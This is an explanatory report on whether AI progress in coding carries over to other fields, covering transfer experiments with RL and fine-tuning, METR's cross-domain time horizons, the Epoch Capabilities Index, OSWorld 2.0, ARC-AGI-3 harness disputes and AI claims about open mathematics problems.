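The paper reports an average of 60.0 for RL on other reasoning tasks, but the four underlying scores average 51.0. Fine-tuning and RL both seem to help on these tasks, partly because of one planning test on which the base model scored 10.7% and both trained models scored above 65%. Without that test, fine-tuning raised the average by about one point and RL by almost ten. On LiveCodeBench, RL on mathematics raised accuracy from 29.7% to 40.6%, while fine-tuning lowered it to 21.9%.

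The contrast is clearest on tasks that need little reasoning. The fine-tuned model's score on IFEval, which tests instruction following, dropped from 69.2% to 42.3%, while the RL model's stayed at about 70%. Huan and colleagues found that fine-tuning changed the model's choice of words much more than RL did, including many words unrelated to the problem. RL mostly changed logical words such as "but" and "so". This makes sense, since RL reinforces the model's own answers, while fine-tuning trains it to imitate another model's writing.

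They also surveyed more than 20 published models and scored each with a "transferability index", which is the average relative gain in another group of tests divided by the average relative gain in mathematics, times 100. A model that improves by 50% in mathematics and 10% elsewhere gets 20. RL-trained models consistently scored higher than fine-tuned ones. However, the index becomes unstable when the gain in mathematics is small, so the raw scores are safer to use. Two fine-tuned models in the controlled study averaged 45.3% and 45.2% on other reasoning, but their indices were 69 and 742 because one of them had barely improved at mathematics.

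Huan and colleagues' results look much more favourable to transfer than Hu and colleagues' results, even though both groups used RL on mathematics. A likely reason is that they started from different models. Huan and colleagues used Qwen3-14B-Base, which had not yet learned to answer questions reliably and so had a lot of room for general improvement. Hu and colleagues' 1.5-billion-parameter model had already learned to reason from R1, and further mathematics training helped it less in other fields. If that is right, the larger gains overstate what more mathematics training would do for a finished commercial model.

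### Taking a tool to another subject

A model may also learn a way of working that is useful in several fields. In *Can Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning Generalize Across Diverse Domains?*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) taught models to use a Python interpreter, a program that runs code and returns the result, by training them only on mathematical problems. They then tested the models on questions from other subjects, such as a chemistry problem in which the model can write a few lines of code to find the pressures of gases at equilibrium.

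Average accuracy on three general benchmarks rose from 44.7% to 53.2% for the 7-billion-parameter model and from 51.8% to 62.0% for the 32-billion-parameter model. Giving the smaller model the interpreter without any training had lowered its average to 38.7%, so access to the tool alone does not explain the gain. The model had to learn when to write code and how to use the output.

The smaller model improved by 13 points on WebInstruct, a broad set of questions from the web, but by only three on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Code helps much more with problems that can be reduced to a calculation than with problems that require scientific knowledge. The full training method rewarded well-formed tool calls as well as correct answers. Without this two-part reward, the smaller model scored 60.2% on WebInstruct, about the same as the untrained model.

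Chen and colleagues attribute the improvement to general habits of tool use. Their main results do not include a model that had the same mathematics training without the interpreter, so some of the improvement may come from better reasoning. Even so, tool use is probably the most practical way that training in coding could help in other fields. Many scientific questions involve some computing, and a model that can reliably write and run a short program has an advantage on them.

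### Does RL add abilities or make them more reliable?

In an early DeepSeek result, RL made right answers more frequent but did not let the model answer questions it could not answer before. Researchers disagree about how general this result is. If RL only brings out abilities the model gained in pretraining, then practice at code can help in another field only where the model already has the ability that field requires.

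The usual evidence is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k independent attempts is right. For a problem that the model solves with probability p,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

and researchers average this over all the problems in a test. With k = 1 it measures reliability. With a large k it comes closer to measuring whether the model can find the answer at all.

Pass@1 and pass@64 can move in opposite directions. Suppose a model solves one problem 30% of the time and another 5% of the time. Its average pass@1 is 17.5%, and its average pass@64 is about 98%. After RL, it solves the easier problem more reliably, 90% of the time, but never solves the harder one. Average pass@1 has risen to 45%, while average pass@64 has fallen to 50%.

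According to Cheng and colleagues, Yue and colleagues reported in 2025 that RL did not improve pass@k when k was large, and concluded that it had not produced new reasoning abilities. Other experiments supported this conclusion by improving models' mathematics with random or wrong rewards, or with a single training example. Random rewards cannot teach a model mathematics, so the ability must have been there already. These effects were strong in Qwen models and much weaker in other families, which is a reason for caution about the transfer studies, many of which use Qwen.

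Cheng and colleagues found that the answer varied with the task and the size of the model. On AIME 2024, their 7-billion-parameter model lost its advantage over the base model at 64 attempts, as Yue and colleagues would expect, but their 32-billion-parameter model stayed ahead throughout. On Zebra Puzzle, both sizes solved problems that the base models did not solve in the same number of attempts. They also cite a team that trained for much longer and found new strategies, especially in areas where the base model had struggled. Cheng and colleagues warn that pass@k is a rough guide to the limits of a model's ability, because it changes with the settings that control how varied the model's answers are.

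More recent figures are just as mixed. *Boosting LLM Reasoning via Human-Inspired Reward Shaping* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports results for several models trained on mathematics with ordinary GRPO, as a comparison for its own method. With the same 1.5-billion-parameter model that Hu and colleagues used, pass@1 on the MATH-500 benchmark rose from 66.0% to 68.9%, while pass@64 fell from 85.0% to 84.0%. With Llama-3.2-3B, pass@1 rose from 24.9% to 34.3% and pass@64 from 32.5% to 45.0%. The claim that RL never extends what a model can do is hard to defend. But the clearest extensions, such as those on Zebra Puzzle, came from training on the task in question, so they are not evidence that new abilities carry over to other fields.

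Reliability is still useful, particularly in fields without automatic checks. A programmer with 64 attempts can run the tests and keep the one that passes, but a lawyer with 64 draft opinions has to read them all.

### Larger models and agents

All these controlled studies used models of 32 billion parameters or fewer and trained them briefly. The three runs by Hu and colleagues lasted 625 steps each, compared with 10,400 for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Model size alone may not affect transfer much. Cheng and colleagues saw similar transfer at 7 and 32 billion parameters, and Hu and colleagues found no clear trend with size among versions of the same models.

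A bigger difference is that leading developers train on many fields at once. When Cheng and colleagues combined all six fields, the resulting model did about as well in each as a model trained on that field alone, and sometimes better. But the mixed run by Hu and colleagues gained 1.9 points on code while losing 3.6 on mathematics and 2.2 on knowledge tasks. Where mixing works, a developer needs transfer less because it can add the missing field directly to training. That requires problems and a usable reward in the field, so the shortage of checks is still a limit.

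Studies of agents come closer to the way people now use coding models. For *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model in one of four text-based environments at a time and tested it in the other three. The environments were an online shop, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, a simulated household and a simulated science laboratory. In preliminary runs, scores in the unfamiliar environments fell as the score in the training environment rose.

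Some environments did less damage than others. Liu and colleagues found that transfer correlated with how much information the agent has to sort through at each step and how much planning the task needs. Realism did not explain the differences, since Sokoban prepared the model for the laboratory better than the household did, even though the household and the laboratory involve similar actions. To test the role of information, they added irrelevant details to what the agent saw without changing the task, and its performance in other environments improved. The evidence on planning is weaker because it is only a correlation across four environments. None of the four involved programming, but a large software project has plenty of irrelevant detail and requires long plans, so by this account it could be a good training environment.

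Two developers of much larger models have reported opposite results. Xiaomi trained an agent on more than 100,000 coding tasks, and *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) credits large-scale RL on code with gains in other agent tasks, mathematics and general reasoning. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports that RL limited to code and search did not improve scores on Tau2Bench, MCP-Mark or MCP-Universe, three benchmarks in which agents use a variety of tools. RL on a broad set of artificial agent tasks did improve these scores.

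Differences in training may explain some of the disagreement. Xiaomi's environments also included web development and general tool use, so its agent had practised some of the skills that the other tests required. DeepSeek's comparison is closer to a test of code alone, although it included search and its models differed in more than their RL tasks. Its result is also less encouraging for anyone hoping that coding practice will produce a general agent. DeepSeek's remedy was to build more kinds of practice task, which is feasible for work that a computer can simulate and score.

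## Do abilities in different fields rise together?

Even if training on coding does not improve other skills, software gains could still be a useful guide to progress in other fields if abilities tend to rise together. Researchers have looked for this pattern by comparing growth rates between fields and by checking whether the models that score highest on one benchmark also score highest on others.

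### Nine benchmarks on one scale

The broadest comparison of growth rates is METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, from July 2025. It applies the 50% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, to fields beyond software. METR ran almost no new tests. It chose nine benchmarks for which it could estimate how long people take and find public scores for many leading models. It then assumed that a model's chance of success follows a logistic curve in the logarithm of task length:

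p = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(−β · log₂(h / t)))

As before, h is the horizon, t is the human time and β is the slope. The new term, c, is the chance of guessing correctly, which is 0.25 for a question with four options and zero for a task without options. When c is zero, doubling t multiplies the odds of failure by e^β.

On METR's software tasks the slope averages about 0.6. For a task four times as long as the horizon, log₂(1/4) is −2, so without guessing p is 1 / (1 + e^1.2), or about 23%. With four options to guess from, it is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.23, or about 42%. (This slope is per doubling. The same curve written with a power of t/h would have an exponent of 0.87.)

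For some benchmarks METR had only an overall percentage, which cannot determine both h and β, so it set β to 0.6 and solved for the horizon h that would produce the score. This works well only when the horizon is close to the length of the benchmark's tasks. If every task took ten minutes, a score of 50% would mean a horizon of ten minutes, 95% would mean five hours, and 97% would mean more than nine. A few mislabelled questions could account for the difference between 95% and 97%.

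By this method, science questions, contest mathematics and software all had time horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes, doubling every two to six months. METR's own software tasks were in the middle of this group, so its best-known trend was not unique to those tasks. In computer use, where a model operates programs and websites, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at a similar rate. METR found no field in which progress was clearly slower than exponential.

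When abilities in two fields grow at the same rate, the weaker one stays a fixed time behind. A 50-fold gap is 5.6 doublings, or just under two years if each doubling takes four months. This agrees with METR's estimate that computer use was about two years behind.

A time horizon is only useful where longer tasks are harder, so the method did not work everywhere. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model, correctly answered 81.7% of questions about videos shorter than two minutes and 67.4% of those about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extrapolating that small drop gives a horizon of more than 1,000 minutes, which means little. METR suspects that a question about a long video takes no more steps to answer than one about a short video.

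### The slower trend in self-driving

Self-driving improved the slowest of the fields METR reported, and was the only one measured with data from everyday use instead of a benchmark. METR used the distance that Tesla's driver-assistance software, Full Self-Driving, covers between disengagements, when the driver has to take over. The distances came from surveys and tracking apps, and METR converted them to time by assuming speeds of 30 miles an hour in cities and 60 on highways.

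If disengagements happen at a constant rate, on average once every k minutes, the chance of driving t minutes without one is e^(−t/k). The horizon is the drive length at which this chance is one half, which is k · ln 2, so software that averages an hour between disengagements has a horizon of about 42 minutes. Tesla's horizon doubled about every 20 months. At that rate, it would grow eightfold in five years, whereas a horizon that doubles every four months would grow about 33,000-fold.

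Tesla's record may not represent self-driving as a whole. Its customers may use the software only on roads where they trust it, and METR thinks that Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, is probably far ahead, but Waymo does not publish the data METR would need to check. Tesla's software is also separate from the language models behind most of the other trends, so its record doesn't measure how quickly those models improve at physical tasks. Still, it shows that AI can improve several times more slowly at a well-funded physical application than at work done in text.

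### How reliable are the trends?

Outside its own software tasks, METR often had to rely on rough estimates of human time.

| Benchmark | Source of the human times |
|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | Average of two experts' times |
| MATH (contest mathematics) | One METR researcher's attempts at 28 problems |
| LiveCodeBench (contest programming) | The same researcher's usual times when practising for job interviews |
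| OSWorld (computer use) | Length of recorded demonstrations, increased to allow for people's failures |
| Tesla Full Self-Driving | Distance driven at assumed speeds |

If all these times were twice as long as they should be, the horizons would be too long but the doubling times would not change. Errors in the spread of task lengths, however, can change the doubling times, and METR says its trends are fairly sensitive to them.

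The choice of benchmarks is a bigger problem for generalising from software. METR notes that benchmark tasks are nearly always cheap to run and score, which makes them easy to improve on through RL. Researchers may also tend to build benchmarks in fields where they expect progress soon. Apart from driving, the study therefore mostly compares fields that share the conditions sceptics use to explain software's success, and sceptics would also expect those fields to advance together.

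AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, has since found a similar rate in cybersecurity. In February 2026 it estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, and two later models exceeded that trend. But cybersecurity is closely related to software, so this adds little evidence about other fields.

METR also points out that management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, depend on skills that these benchmarks mostly leave out. Because computer use was the only field in the study with a short horizon, METR could not say whether weak fields usually catch up or stall.

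### Did computer use catch up?

The original OSWorld benchmark consists of short tasks in ordinary desktop programs. People complete about 72% of them, and the median task takes roughly two minutes. In 2025 Ho put the best AI systems at a little over 40%. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) reports that by June 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 had reached 83.5% on a revised version, OSWorld-Verified, which is higher than the human score on the original.

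XLANG Lab built OSWorld 2.0 because those tasks had become too easy to show what agents could not do. It has 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. In one, the agent must file an expense claim by reading the company's guide, matching receipts in an email account to bank charges, and finding the employee's details in an earlier report. A new email may change what the claim should contain while the agent is working. If the evidence conflicts, the agent should ask the user before submitting anything.

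Tasks have an average of 27 checkpoints. Full completion means passing all of them, and partial credit reflects how many the agent passed. Opus 4.8 had the best result in the paper, with 20.6% full completion and 54.8% partial credit, at a cost of about $72 per task. The wide gap between the two scores is natural with so many checkpoints, since an agent that passed each of 27 independent checkpoints 95% of the time would finish only a quarter of its tasks. Full completion is the more useful figure for most office work, because an expense claim with one wrong amount has to be redone.

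Completion rates fell steeply as tasks got longer. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20% to 24% of tasks that take people less than 45 minutes. No model in that comparison completed any task longer than 163 minutes.

The reasons agents fail at computer use have changed too. METR had suggested that poor tools for operating the screen might explain the short horizons in computer use, because more than 75% of the failures sampled for the original OSWorld involved inaccurate mouse clicks. In OSWorld 2.0, agents mostly clicked and coded well enough, but they forgot requirements, missed information that arrived partway through, guessed when they should have asked, and did not check the result. They spent less than 7% of their effort recovering from mistakes or repairing them.

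Coding skill helped directly with some of these tasks. About 78% of GPT-5.5's effort went to writing code, calling other programs or editing files. It did well on tasks with a structured interface that code could access, and worse when a requirement appeared only on the screen.

Treating every task as taking the median time, METR's method gives a rough estimate of how the computer-use horizon has changed. Ho's figure of just over 40% corresponds to a horizon of a little over one minute, while Opus 4.8 has a horizon of about 12 minutes on the old benchmark and 20 minutes on the new one. The low completion rate on tasks under 45 minutes suggests that 20 minutes is too high, and none of these numbers is precise. Still, they suggest that the computer-use horizon has doubled every three or four months, about as fast as the software horizon, but remains much shorter. Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier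 model, had a software horizon of about 12 hours, which is 36 to 60 times as long as Opus 4.8's computer-use horizon.

Companies have reported higher scores since June, though under different conditions. Steel.dev, a site that collects published results, lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 41.7% full completion and 77.9% partial credit, but Anthropic changed some of the tasks and the grading for that run. OpenAI reports 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra and 65.7% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Steel.dev classes the Astra figure as partial credit on a subset of the tasks. It also lists an agent from Simular with 73.0% partial credit but only 28.25% full completion, so Astra's score is a poor guide to how many tasks it finished.

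### One number for many benchmarks

Growth rates need an estimate of human time for every task. Another approach uses only the models' scores. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines 41 benchmarks into one number for each model, as Epoch AI explains. The core of the index, as set out in Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI*, is a formula for the score that model m should get on benchmark b:

score(m, b) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α_b · (C_m − D_b)))

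Here C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and α_b is how steeply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The curve has the same shape as METR's, but Epoch estimates difficulty from the models' results. When several models take both an old benchmark and a new one, Epoch can use their scores to estimate how much harder the new one is, and then compare models that have taken only one of the two.

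The index's units are arbitrary. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. When it launched the index, a five-point gain corresponded to roughly a doubling of METR's time horizon.

The formula assumes that a single number can describe a model's ability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, acknowledges that this cannot be fully true, since one model may be better at coding and another at understanding images. Even so, the single number predicts most benchmark scores well.

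Epoch also publishes separate indices for software and mathematics, but they can't be used to compare progress between the two. Epoch scales each one to rise at the same overall pace as the general index, so the lines would run roughly parallel even if one field had improved much faster than the other. The separate indices can only show whether a model is unusually strong or weak in a field compared with other models.

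### How strong is the common factor?

Epoch AI compared how models ranked on pairs of benchmarks, using the models tested on both. The median rank correlation was 0.73, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Correlations were nearly as high between benchmarks of different kinds as between benchmarks of the same kind.

Part of this correlation comes from comparing old models with new ones. In a school with pupils aged 5 to 18, reading scores and long-jump distances would correlate strongly because older pupils do better at both. Within a single class, the correlation might disappear. Similarly, Epoch warns that models released years apart will rank in the same order on almost any benchmark. METR's results, for example, include models from 2019 to 2025. A correlation across generations shows that abilities have improved together, but not that a model unusually good at coding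 for its generation will be unusually good at anything else.

Other researchers have used principal component analysis. Its first component is the weighted sum of benchmark scores that accounts for the most variation between models, and its second is the sum, uncorrelated with the first, that accounts for the most of what remains. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first component accounts for about half of the variation, and every benchmark Epoch lists for it has a weight of the same sign. A model that does well on one of these benchmarks therefore tends to do well on the others.

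Analyses of fewer benchmarks tend to find a larger share. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) gives 79.4% for recent leading models. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) gives 75% for 156 models on ten benchmarks, using factor analysis, a related method. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) gives the highest figure, 90%, but covers 19 models and only five benchmarks, all tests of mathematics, short programs or academic knowledge. The percentages are not strictly comparable because factor analysis, unlike principal component analysis, allows for errors specific to each benchmark (*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, 2026).

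Particular skills can also be weakly linked even when the share is high. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* reports a correlation of 0.04 between the HumanEval programming test and MMLU-Pro, a hard test of general knowledge. MMLU-Pro was not among the five benchmarks behind the 90% figure.

The second component is small, and researchers disagree about what it captures. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* it accounts for 7% of the variation and separates school mathematics and short programs from harder mathematics and science. In Epoch's larger collection it is only borderline significant. Models that score high on it there are good at multi-step tasks, such as office work and computer use, but comparatively weak at vision and advanced mathematics. Epoch named it "Claudiness" because the five highest-scoring models were all versions of Claude.

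These analyses compare AI models only with one another. *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* tries to put people on the same scale, but some benchmarks are trivial for humans and hard for AI. No single ranking of difficulty fits both humans and AI, so the article tries four separate axes of skill. A general factor among AI models can therefore exist even if the models have large gaps in tasks almost anyone can do.

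### Why would scores rise together?

A common factor could have several causes, with different implications for what happens after a sudden improvement in coding. If the cause is training transfer, other fields would improve too, even if the developer had worked only on code. The controlled experiments found some transfer, mostly between similar fields, but it seems too uneven to explain such a strong factor by itself.

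Another possible cause is computing power. Epoch AI notes that general capability correlates strongly with both the computing power used in training and the release date. If a model improves at coding because it is larger and was trained on more data, its other scores should improve too. Extra practice on programming tasks, however, could improve its coding without improving those scores.

Abilities may also rise together because developers are training models on every field at once. Epoch AI contrasts a "deep" world, where one underlying ability governs performance on most tasks, with a "contingent" one, where developers must work on each ability separately but do so because customers want them all. In the contingent world, coding and law might improve together for years because the same company paid to improve both, and benchmark scores would look much the same as in the deep world.

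Claude's profile is a small piece of evidence that AI gains in a field depend on developers training for that field. Anthropic concentrated on coding agents, and its models did not become equally good at mathematics. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found the software advantage in most generations of Claude. The mathematics gap may be closing, though, since the mathematics scores of Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were both within one point of their general scores. Coding skill may eventually have helped with mathematics, or Anthropic may have trained harder on mathematics, and we can't tell which from the scores.

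Epoch AI considers developers' heavy spending on practice tasks for particular industries to be stronger evidence, because developers would have less reason to buy these tasks if general ability improved everything. This is not conclusive, since training on the purchased tasks might also improve abilities in many other fields. A better test would check whether an unusual skill that no developer had trained for still followed the general factor. Outsiders have trouble choosing such a skill because they do not know what the models have seen in training.

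If the contingent view is right, progress can remain broad for as long as companies can afford to cover more fields and can obtain training data and a usable measure of success in each one. Such data and measures are hardest to obtain for slow experiments and physical work.

### Little evidence about physical work

The benchmarks with the most weight in Epoch's two components all take place on a computer. The closest to physical work is probably VPCT, in which a model predicts how a ball in a picture will roll. VPCT has a negative weight in Claudiness, so models that were relatively good at acting on a computer tended to be relatively poor at this test. This is only weak evidence because the component is barely significant, but it doesn't support the idea that better software agents will also understand the physical world better.

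Robot benchmarks for language models are only beginning to appear. In November 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models, previewed a test in which language models control a simulated humanoid robot on ten household and industrial tasks. A month earlier it had previewed one with physical robot arms. Once researchers have results from such tests for many models, they can check whether the general factor extends to controlling robots.

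Forecasts for physical work depend heavily on the assumed growth rate. If METR's two-minute horizon for making coffee doubled every four months, it would reach an eight-hour working day in less than three years. At the rate METR measured for Tesla's self-driving system, it would take about 13 years.

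## Can strong coding models solve unfamiliar problems?

The benchmarks on which scores have risen together mostly cover subjects that are common in training data. Unfamiliar problems are a harder test of whether skills transfer. A problem may be unfamiliar because its rules are new, as in a newly invented board game. It may have no worked examples in the training data, like an unproved conjecture. Or it may need ideas from two fields that people rarely combine. Each of these is a matter of degree, since a new game may still resemble many older ones.

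Leading models now do well on the best-known tests of this kind, but people disagree about why. Skills learned on software and other subjects may carry over to new problems, or developers may have trained their models for these particular tests or be using far more computing power on each problem.

### Puzzles and games without instructions

The AI researcher François Chollet devised the ARC-AGI tests to measure how well a system handles problems it has never seen (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence). Each ARC-AGI-2 task shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. According to *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), the tasks need only elementary knowledge, and each one is unique, so a model cannot memorise it in advance. The designers also tried to avoid puzzles that a computer could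 solve by trying huge numbers of simple programs.

In May 2025 the best models scored about 3% on ARC-AGI-2. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI*, a survey from March 2026, still reported scores below 20% for language models, although they scored over 90% on many tests of general knowledge. It concluded that broad knowledge and reasoning about new problems were separate challenges. By July 2026 the best models had passed 90% on ARC-AGI-2 as well.

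ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the grids with simple games that come without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how Astra played one called s5i5. The player presses points on a screen that shows coloured parts. One point lengthens a part, another shortens a different part, and a third rotates something. The player can learn what each point does only by trying it, and has to guess which arrangement of the parts will complete the level because the game gives little sign of progress.

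By level 8, Astra's notes listed the length of each part, the direction of the hub and the screen position of each control. One plan was to extend the part with colour number 8 to length 3, retract the part with colour number 10 to length 2, and then shorten number 8 to length 1. A player cannot just repeat what worked before. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025) explains that each game in the preview version of ARC-AGI-3 had eight to ten levels, and every new level added mechanics.

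A program might complete some levels by trying everything if it had enough attempts, and the preview's final evaluation allowed up to 96,000 steps per game. The full benchmark therefore scores a model on how few actions it takes compared with people, and doesn't count thinking between actions. ARC Prize had about 500 members of the public play the games, and its human baseline for each level is the median number of actions among those who completed it. ARC-AGI-3 thus tests how well a player handles a game on first exposure, since one who needs a lot of practice to learn a game scores badly even after mastering it.

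### Why one model has two scores

Every leading model scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3 at its launch, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. The table shows how scores have changed since then. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) is the source for the latest scores, which the ARC Prize Foundation published on December 4.

| Model | Reported in 2026 | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
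|---|---|---|---|
| Best model at release | March | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December | 81.2% | – |

The two harnesses differ in what they keep from one action to the next. The Standard harness discards the model's reasoning after each action, except for any notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter uses memory features designed by the model's developer. For Astra, the adapter keeps the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses the record when it gets too long.

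ARC Prize introduced the second harness after a dispute with OpenAI. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) argued that the official test understated GPT-5.6 Sol's ability. With its reasoning preserved and its records condensed, Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model had officially passed the first level. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize replied that it used the same basic setup for every company to keep the comparison fair.

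The adapter gives the model no information about a game's rules or goal, so Astra still had to work both out to score 99.9%. Memory seems to have been its main obstacle on the Standard harness. Astra scored at least 96.7% with the adapter at every reasoning setting, including no reasoning, but between 17.5% and 62.7% with the Standard harness. On the Standard harness, it did better with no reasoning than with a little, and ARC Prize doesn't explain why.

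Scores measure progress between models only when they come from the same harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many people compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the scores came from different harnesses. On the Standard harness, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra 62.7%, which is still a very large gain for models released so close together. That harness is better for comparing companies, while the adapter better shows what a product can do, because customers can use the same memory features.

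Older models may also have been more capable than their official scores suggested. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% with the company's own harness, compared with 30.16% officially. Strands ran the test itself, probably on different games, since outside developers cannot see the games used for the official score.

With the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected models to need many more actions than people even once they could complete the games. The people in the comparison were untrained and had no scratch pad, so a practised puzzle solver might do much better than the baseline. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the view that models learn only from huge numbers of attempts, because Astra needed very little experience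 of each new game, although it had needed a great deal of training beforehand.

### Using code to understand a game

Coding skill can directly help a model with an unfamiliar game if the model is allowed to write programs. ARC Prize also ran Astra on a maze game called tu93 using PRO-LONG, a harness that lets the model run code. Astra first wrote a program to find routes through the maze. When guards appeared, it wrote another for the rules of combat, and later a third to model moving patrols. It also wrote one that compared its predictions with what happened on the screen.

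Astra thus turned much of the game into a programming exercise. Once a program described the rules correctly, ordinary search could find a route. ARC Prize treats such results as the joint performance of the model and its tools, because the human players could not run code. The approach seems to be spreading. Faisal reports that in the winning paper of ARC Prize's 2026 contest, a model received a full history of its game and could search it with code.

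Astra wrote notes in a compact, code-like shorthand even when it had nowhere to run code. The sceptic Gary Marcus has argued for years that AI needs explicit symbolic models of the world, and he called this shorthand vindicating in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026). He added that nobody yet knows how robust the ability is.

Astra's games show that coding skill is useful on unfamiliar problems when the model can describe the problem in a program. They are weaker evidence that practice at programming improves reasoning in general. Showing that training on code taught Astra to reason this way would require a comparison with a similar model that had seen less code, and OpenAI hasn't published one. In controlled experiments by Cheng and colleagues, training on other fields barely improved scores on ARC-AGI puzzles, though their models were far smaller than Astra.

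### Training for the test

Developers can also raise a score by training on problems like those in the test. This is easiest when the format is public and stays the same for years, as ARC-AGI's grid format did. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) warns that even carefully made sets of fixed puzzles become vulnerable as developers gather training data aimed at them. A model may then do well on the benchmark without improving much at anything else, a problem called overfitting.

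Specialised work has greatly raised scores in ARC Prize's public contest. The winning score on ARC-AGI-2's private puzzles rose from 24% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026. A model with only 76 million parameters, about a twentieth the size of the smallest model in the transfer experiments, reached 35.69% on the public leaderboard. It was trained from scratch, with no earlier training on software, yet it scored far above the leading commercial models of May 2025. A high score on ARC-AGI-2 is therefore weak evidence of broad ability.

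ARC-AGI-3 is harder to prepare for because the official games differ from the 25 public ones. ARC Prize (2026) reports that one contestant found results on the public games to be a poor guide to the official leaderboard, and got their best run with all the program's extra machinery switched off. But companies can build thousands of games in the same style, and these suit RL because each one automatically signals when the player completes a level. A model can't have memorised solutions to the hidden games, but it may have been trained on similar ones.

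So Astra's score is good evidence that it can learn new rules within a known type of game. ARC Prize stresses the limits of the format, in which every action has a fixed result and every goal is definite. The foundation is developing ARC-AGI-4 to test whether models can produce new ideas as well as apply existing ones. Faisal says the foundation wants to release it in early 2027.

### Mathematics that nobody had solved

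Mathematics offers a stricter test, because developers cannot train a model on the answer to a problem that nobody has solved. Tier 4 of Epoch AI's FrontierMath, the best-known hard benchmark, is not quite as strict, because its research-level problems have definite answers that their authors already knew. The best score was about 5% in July 2025, and GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026, as Entrepreneur's *AI Benchmark Scores Don’t Tell the Whole Story* notes. Epoch corrected errors in the problem set between those dates, so the scores are not strictly comparable, but the corrections could hardly explain a rise of more than 90 points.

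For FrontierMath Erdős, Epoch used open problems instead. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician who keeps a catalogue of questions posed or studied by Paul Erdős, chose 68 that seemed the most difficult and interesting. An answer to any of them had to be worth a paper in a high-level journal. The model gets one attempt to prove or disprove each statement in the proof-checking language Lean, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours of working time per problem. It has no internet access, but it can consult 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022.

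Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, tested five models this way, and GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, or 3%. That is a low score, but a professional mathematician given three days and $300 would probably solve none. The score also shows how often the model failed. Earlier AI solutions of open problems, which Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) calls an existence proof, show that AI can do such work but not how often it fails.

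By October 29, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to the benchmark's web page, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions came from 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model and published by OpenAI on October 6. None of the models that Epoch had tested by then had a published training cutoff later than June, before anyone had solved these problems. Later models may have seen the solutions, so Epoch plans to drop the affected problems when it compares those models.

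Some evidence also suggests that models can combine distant fields. Quanta Magazine describes an AI solution from earlier in 2026 that used a branch of mathematics nobody had successfully applied to the problem before. Within days, related techniques had solved other important problems, which suggests that the first success was not just luck.

### Which results have been checked?

On September 8, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. The problem is whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down, with its speed rising to infinity in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) says that it can, and comes with a Lean proof. The proof covers a fluid pushed by an outside force, which the prize rules allow.

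Several claims of similar importance followed. The table gives their status in late November, based mainly on Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* and *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026).

| Claim | Checks so far | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes with an outside force (OpenAI, September 8) | Lean proof; Clay says the problem has "apparently been settled" | Clay's review; the paper and the Lean proof differ |
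| 722 manuscripts (OpenAI, October 6) | Lean proofs for many | OpenAI says the rest could contain errors |
| Existence of Yang–Mills theory, a framework in physics (OpenAI, October 26) | None outside OpenAI and its committee of physicists | OpenAI has not released the 1,147-page proof |
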